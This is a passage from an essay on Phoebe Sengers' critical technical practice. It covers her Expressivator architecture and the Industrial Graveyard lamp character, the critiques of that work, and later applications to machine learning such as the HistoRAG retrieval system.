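At Cornell, Sengers moved further from Agre's starting point. In *Culturally Embedded Computing*, Sengers, Kaye, Boehner and colleagues (2004) say that Agre aimed mainly to improve technology, while they also build systems that comment on technology's place in culture and history. They want to change how people think about technology as well as what people can do with it.

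One of their systems, the Influencing Machine, consisted of a wooden mailbox, art postcards and a projection of childlike scribbles. Each postcard carried a barcode that altered the machine's internal model of 11 opposing pairs of emotions, and the model changed the drawings and sounds. The group deliberately made these changes hard to read so that visitors would argue about whether a machine can have emotions. Many visitors did, but some older visitors and people less used to computers felt intimidated. A later display was meant to reflect the mood of an office. The designers wanted people to find their own interpretations of it, but people kept asking the researchers for the right one.

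Agre asked technical workers to reflect on their own assumptions. In Sengers' version, designers still do this, but they also try to provoke reflection in users, and they judge a system partly by whether it does so. A puzzling machine can succeed by this standard even if it solves no technical problem.

Sengers and her colleagues developed critical technical practice further in "Reflective Design" (2005). *Double Binds and Double Blinds* (Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers, 2015) describes that paper as turning the practice from a way of resolving particular impasses into a method for every stage of a technology's design and use. The 2015 paper also reports that the practice never had the lasting influence on AI that Agre had hoped for, but that critically oriented research had taken off in HCI. AI researchers enthusiastically adopted Pengi's techniques but not its criticism. Agre had foreseen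 how this could happen. A working system needs many methods besides the new one, and the familiar ones "may distort the novel method back toward the traditional mechanisms".

Khovanskaya and colleagues think the danger is smaller in HCI, where some reviewers are trained in critical work. But HCI researchers must usually show that a system works by testing it with people, and the standard tests rest on the field's older assumptions. A critic who adopts these tests to be taken seriously may treat participants in ways the critic set out to question.

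### Applications to machine learning

Critical technical practice has since returned to AI, which now consists largely of machine learning. In *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025) examined three products: Clue, an app that predicts menstrual cycles; a fitness app that adjusts a user's social surroundings to motivate exercise; and the Oura ring, which classifies its wearer's state of well-being. They used their own experiences with such products to find mismatches between the models and daily life, and traced these to modelling assumptions, such as that bodies are regular and that a person is either healthy or ill. They then proposed models centred on irregular cycles and uncertain transitions between states. This is close to the inversion that Sengers found in Agre, although the proposed models are speculative. Zhu and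 colleagues cite both Agre and Sengers, and credit Sengers and her co-authors with inviting designers to reflect on what their field treats as central and what it leaves at the margins.

In *HistoRAG*, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) changed a working system, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for passages similar to a query and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer. They applied it to 102,189 articles published between 1950 and 1979 in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. When they searched for passages about computers using 1970s vocabulary, none of the fifty passages retrieved came from the 1950s, when the magazine still wrote of "electronic brains". Combining the vocabulary of all three decades helped, but only 4.2% of the results came from 1950 to 1954, a period with 10.9% of the articles.

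The standard design treats similarity to the query as relevance, which suits a search for one fact but not a study of how ideas changed. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann therefore divided the thirty years into shorter periods and retrieved the same number of passages from each. They also separated searching from interpretation, so a historian must approve the sources before a language model analyses them. Between these two steps, another model scores each passage against the historian's written criteria and must give its reasons before the score. In a test on 120 passages from readers' letters, these scores correlated only weakly with similarity (0.275, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A 1956 text about workers' fear of automation scored nine out of ten, although it was among the least similar to the query.

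The search results show a fault in the standard design for this purpose, and the division into periods necessarily corrects it. The weak correlation is less informative, because the model's score is a judgement and not an independent measure of relevance. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann leave open whether the whole system helps historians do better research. Their survey of earlier work traces critical technical practice to Agre and does not mention Sengers, though a project in which historians' theory helps set the technical problem fits her 2004 definition more easily than his.

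## What a hybrid practitioner does: from critique to a working program

In her own project, Sengers started with a technical fault, diagnosed it in cultural terms, and then built a program meant to correct it. She outlines the project near the end of the essay and gives the details in her dissertation and her 2004 chapter on narrative.

### Characters that fell apart

In 1992, thirteen researchers, including members of the Oz Project, built a virtual world of small, emotional characters called Woggles. A Woggle could sleep, dance, mope, fight or play follow-the-leader. As Sengers recounts in her dissertation, the team wrote each behaviour separately in a programming language called Hap. Each worked well by itself, but combining them caused problems. A Woggle might fight and sleep at the same time, which the team called "emergent nightmares". A Woggle startled out of sleep might go through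 several other activities with its eyes still shut. Others switched back and forth between two behaviours until something in their surroundings changed. Under deadline pressure, the team allowed only one major behaviour at a time and reset the body between behaviours, which helped, though the problems kept recurring.

Bryan Loyall, one of Hap's creators, thought that many of the problems came from a bug in how the program handled conflicting goals. Sengers agrees that the bug was partly responsible, but reports that substantial problems remained after it was fixed. She also found the fault in Silas, a virtual dog that Bruce Blumberg built with the Hamsterdam architecture. Silas jumped from one recognisable behaviour to another, often with nothing to connect them. Brooks had said that integrating more than a dozen behaviours in one agent was an open challenge for the field.

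Sengers blames incoherent behaviour on the way designers work. To build an artificial dog, a designer picks out things dogs do, such as eating, sleeping and playing fetch, and writes a nearly independent piece of program for each. Another mechanism chooses among them from moment to moment. A real dog can be half asleep or do something that has no name, but the artificial dog is always doing something on the designer's list, and people soon learn the list. Sengers calls this division of behaviour into separate units atomization. Programmers cannot simply give it up, because a large program whose parts all depend on one another is too hard to write and debug. She calls this a catch-22, since the atomization that makes the code manageable also makes the behaviour incoherent.

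### The factory and the hospital

Sengers attributes the fault to "boxology", a satirical term from the agent researchers Paolo Petta and Robert Trappl for explaining things as tidy black boxes that barely interact. She traces the habit to industrial culture. Factory managers divided a craftworker's job into standard steps, and followers of Frederick Taylor's scientific management then prescribed the worker's movements within each step. Production became more efficient, but workers found the work mindless because it used only a small part of their abilities.

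Sengers finds a similar process in psychiatric institutions, where staff interpret whatever a patient says or does as a symptom. This part of the dissertation grew out of a week she spent in a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 1991 as a patient with depression. She came away thinking that the more closely an institution monitors and classifies people's experience, the less it understands them.

Sengers' main source here is the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, a leading figure in antipsychiatry, which opposed mainstream psychiatric practice in the 1960s and 1970s. Laing described a patient, Julie, whose speech seemed to come from several partly independent systems, each with its own memory and drives. Sengers found this "eerily similar" to an agent made of separate behaviours. Laing argued that psychiatrists made such patients harder to understand by describing them as collections of symptoms. With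 Aaron Esterson, he studied eleven patients in the context of their families. One believed that other people controlled her thoughts, and her parents turned out to be regularly telling her that they knew better than she did what she was thinking. The delusion made sense in this context, though Sengers points out that understanding a patient is not the same as curing her.

Sengers calls the incoherence of agents "schizophrenia". In her 2004 chapter she acknowledges that this is "a loaded term", and in her dissertation she adds that schizophrenia is a serious syndrome and that she does not mean to make light of anyone's suffering. The essay also uses a second psychiatric metaphor, saying that AI's neglect of subjective experience has produced agents handicapped by what could "metaphorically, be termed autism". She defines what schizophrenia means in an agent and discusses patients' experience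 of it at length, but she does neither for autism. Using a diagnosis as shorthand for a lack of inner life also comes close to what she criticises in psychiatry, where a label takes the place of a person.

The comparison with patients breaks down in an important way because an agent has no life outside its program. Laing thought that Julie's self really was divided, but he also held that the behaviour of patients like her had a meaning, which others could find by learning about their lives. A psychiatrist can therefore look for connections that already exist, while an agent builder has to supply them. The fault can also be explained without the history of factories. Separately written behaviours will fit together badly whether programmers separate them because of Taylor's influence or because long programs are hard to write, and Sengers herself notes that researchers in many sciences, and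 in the humanities, divide up their material in similar ways. The comparison with patients was more useful as a source of remedies. If Laing could make sense of patients by putting them back in context, an agent builder could try the same with agents.

### An agent as communication

Sengers calls her approach socially situated AI. Alternative AI researchers already designed agents for their physical environment, and Sengers also considers the people around them: the designer, the audience, and the colleagues and funders whose aims affect what gets built. She treats an agent as a communication from its designer to an audience. Someone who builds an artificial cat has ideas about why the cat does what it does, and the design succeeds only if the people watching can pick up those ideas.

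This suggests a way out of the catch-22. The programmer must give up separate behaviours if an agent's coherence has to be in its code, but can keep them if coherence is something that viewers find in a performance. The programmer can then work on what viewers see when the agent switches from one behaviour to another.

At first, Sengers only smoothed these changes, so that one behaviour gradually turned into the next. In the dissertation, she reports that this kept agents from looking "transparently bad" but didn't necessarily make them look good. She then turned to animation and to narrative psychology, a field developed by Jerome Bruner. Narrative psychologists hold that people explain objects, such as clocks, by cause and effect, but make sense of intentional behaviour by turning it into a story about what someone is trying to achieve and why.

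Sengers took three requirements from Bruner's account of stories. An event's meaning depends on its context and on who interprets it. Characters act for reasons, which matter at least as much as what they do. Events in a story affect later events, whereas an agent's behaviours merely follow one another. The Expressivator, the agent architecture she built by extending Hap, has a mechanism for each requirement.

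### Signs, transitions and metalevel controls

The Expressivator uses signs and signifiers to deal with context. Designers usually divide an agent's activity according to what the program has to do, but a designer using the Expressivator divides it according to what a viewer should understand. A sign is a small set of movements that viewers are likely to interpret in a particular way. After the agent makes these movements, the program stores a token with a label, such as "noticed possible insult", and any useful details, such as who delivered it. Low-level signifiers combine signs and other actions to show an immediate physical activity, and high-level signifiers combine low-level ones to show a larger activity.

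The program also records what the audience has probably understood so far. This record lags behind the agent's actions because viewers need time to interpret them. If a character starts banging its head, viewers have to see several blows before they realise what it is doing. The designer therefore has the program record a signifier, along with the time, only once viewers should have recognised it. Other behaviours can use this record, so the same movement can have different meanings early and late in a story.

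Transitions show why a character changes what it is doing. They are special behaviours that run between two signifiers. A transition trigger runs in the background and checks for a particular combination of conditions, for example that a character is exploring and that someone it fears is approaching. When the conditions are met, the trigger records which behaviour should stop, which should replace it, and why. A transition daemon that has been waiting for that reason to be recorded then chooses how the character will act it out before the new behaviour begins.

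Metalevel controls make this possible by letting behaviours affect one another directly. A behaviour can check which others are running, delete another behaviour, start a new one, change another's internal variables or stop it from moving the body. A transition can also use these controls to alter the behaviour that follows. If a guard forces a character to do an unpleasant chore, the transition can make the character glance at the guard in annoyance while doing it. Sengers admits that such controls violate alternative AI's principle that behaviours should interact as little as possible.

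### The lamp and the schedule

Sengers tried out the Expressivator in the Industrial Graveyard, an animated junkyard with two characters. The Patient is a discarded lamp, and the Overseer is its nurse and guard. According to her dissertation, the user plays an auditor for the company that runs the junkyard. The user can move a camera and order the Overseer to harass the Patient, but cannot help the Patient. A graph rates the Patient's conduct by how much the angles of its body change, so the Patient scores best when it is motionless. Sengers wanted users to feel uncomfortable in this role and to experience what such a measurement leaves out.

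In the scene that Sengers analyses most closely, the Patient notices a schedule of daily activities on the fence and goes over to read it. The Overseer comes up, changes the time to ten o'clock, when exercise is scheduled, and makes the Patient exercise. Viewers need to understand that the Patient changes activity because the Overseer is enforcing the schedule.

Without transitions, the Patient, a lamp, starts exercising the instant it senses the Overseer. The program has selected the right behaviour, but viewers see the lamp reading and then exercising, with nothing to connect the two.

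With transitions, the Patient glances at the Overseer and goes back to reading. It has been terrified of the Overseer until now, so viewers are likely to conclude that it hasn't yet realized who is behind it. Suddenly it starts and looks back. It checks the time and the schedule, whirls round to face the Overseer and exercises frantically, then loses enthusiasm as the Overseer leaves. Its glances direct attention to the Overseer, the clock and the schedule, which together explain why it switches from reading to exercising, and the frantic exercise shows that it is still afraid. Viewers need to have seen the earlier scenes to understand the first glance.

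### How well it worked

Sengers thought the Expressivator's greatest conceptual problem was the number of transitions a designer might have to write. The Patient had eight high-level signifiers, so there were 8 × 7 = 56 possible changes between them, counting each direction separately. She wrote 15. For the 16 low-level signifiers she wrote 25, since these needed transitions only when they belonged to the same high-level signifier. Many of the possible changes made no practical sense, and she also wrote some general transitions that could lead into a behaviour from any other.

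These numbers are encouraging, but they come from one character with eight major behaviours, fewer than the dozen Brooks had in mind. A character with twenty would have 380 possible changes from one behaviour to another, and the Patient is little guide to how many of those a designer would have to write.

There is less evidence that viewers understood the Patient better. "One example does not a full proof make", Sengers writes of the schedule scene, and she refers sceptics to her dissertation for more. She recognises that giving viewers more information about a character's reasons doesn't guarantee that they will understand those reasons. The animation was so poor that users sometimes had trouble interpreting simple movements, and the method depends on viewers being able to tell a sigh from a cough. Part of the difficulty was that Hap's "mind" issued commands that the body carried out by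 itself, which made precise timing impossible.

A user study could have settled some of this. In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Sengers thanks James Lester for helping to design one, which "unfortunately never came into being". The obvious test would have been to show people the scene with or without transitions and ask them why the lamp had started to exercise. A third group could have watched the same glances and starts written as one long Hap behaviour, to check whether the Expressivator contributed anything beyond better acting. Its advantage might have been mainly for programmers. Sengers reports that it saved hours of adjusting behaviours that would otherwise compete for control of the agent's body, though this is her own experience with her own system.

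Sengers also may not have needed much of the theory. She credits earlier researchers on believable agents, including Loyall and Blumberg, with paying increasing attention to how audiences perceive a character. She also cites Hamsterdam as a precedent for her metalevel controls, because it let an inactive behaviour suggest actions for the active one to perform on the side. An engineer could have developed the Expressivator from this earlier work without reading about Taylor or Laing.

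There is better evidence that narrative psychology made a difference. Sengers already thought of agents as communication when she wrote the earlier version, which only smoothed over changes in behavior, and she found it inadequate. In the later version, a transition had to show why the behavior changed, and the schedule scene depends on this. But between the two versions she also studied *Luxo, Jr.*, an animated film about a pair of lamps, so animators may deserve part of the credit.

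Sengers set out to correct a fault in agents whose programmers wrote each behaviour by hand and then joined the behaviours together. Her result does not carry over directly to an agent built on a trained language model, which has no comparable list of behaviours. Such an agent may still change course in ways that puzzle people, but a displayed reason would be less reassuring than it is with the Patient. Sengers wrote both the condition that makes the Patient change and the performance that explains the change, so she could make sure they matched. With a trained model, the explanation may differ from what produced the behaviour.

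### Whose story is it?

Suchman found that the critique and the system were presented together but not integrated, and she also objected to the idea behind the system. She argued that a story designed to be understood is profoundly different from how people make sense of one another, because people produce that understanding together. Outside a program, no designer stipulates people's reasons for acting, and nobody can definitively track what they have communicated. The Expressivator relies on such tracking when it records that viewers must have recognised a signifier. Suchman used the example of schizophrenia herself, to show how provisional and fragile everyone's stories are. She concluded that "Life is only metaphorically a story" and wondered whether Sengers might better describe her project as a new genre of animation.

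Sengers agreed that life is not a story, and added that the Patient is therefore not alive. In her view, a story about life should always be traceable to an accountable teller. She had made the Patient a cartoon and the interface unfriendly so that users would notice that somebody had built the system for a purpose. She wrote that the story was also her own, and cited her 1995 article on institutionalization.

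This answers any suspicion that Sengers had mistaken a program for a living thing, but it leaves the audience with little part in making the story. She conceded that she had provided "prepackaged narrative". She had decided on every behaviour and transition in advance, and the system's task was to convey those decisions to the user intact. This concession is serious because she had derived the Expressivator from an account of narrative in which interpreters help determine what events mean.

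Sengers contrasted the Patient with *Petit Mal*, a robot by Simon Penny that moves among its audience. It does little more than navigate and avoid obstacles, but people regularly see much more complicated behaviour in it. Penny did not intend them to see anything in particular, and Sengers thought this openness gave the robot a liveliness the Patient lacked. But she doubted that he could make its behaviour much more complex without greatly restricting what people could see in it. She suggested trying something between the two.

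Sengers also defended working inside agent research. In her reading, someone who followed Suchman's advice might decide that the field carried too much cultural baggage and call for a complete break with it. She granted that such criticism can be useful but maintained that agent builders would not listen to critics who never took part in their field. She presented a paper on comprehensible agents at a major international AI conference in 1999, so her technical work did get a hearing, but this is weaker evidence that the cultural critique persuaded her audience there.

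### Working between two fields

In the essay, Sengers tells humanists that they can gain from this kind of work. Practising AI had deepened her analysis of alternative AI as a product of industrial culture and let her trace its metaphors into the details of the technology. Her experience with the Woggles supports this claim. She had watched their behaviours lose coherence as she and her colleagues combined them, and she notes in the dissertation that such faults are easiest to notice when watching or programming an agent and only sometimes visible in research reports. Critics who build systems can also see their criticism change something. Sengers hoped that examples like hers would give scientists and humanists grounds for mutual respect, and that "Science Debates" might replace the Science Wars.

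Sengers writes that people generally did research combining AI and cultural theory "under-the-table", because research communities formed around technical applications rather than an interest in other disciplines. She thought practitioners would probably need their own mailing lists, workshops, conferences and journals. But they worked on such different technologies that each might also need a specialised technical audience, which could divide a new community.

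In the meantime, Sengers depended heavily on sympathetic individuals. In her dissertation's acknowledgements, she credited Ronald Judy with most of the work of getting her interdisciplinary programme through the English department, and Bates with supporting her for years, even when her work seemed to him incomprehensible or bizarre. She filled the dissertation's margins with notes explaining Marxism to engineers and knowledge representation to humanists. Even so, she warned readers at the start that a thesis written between two fields with so little in common was "likely to please no one".
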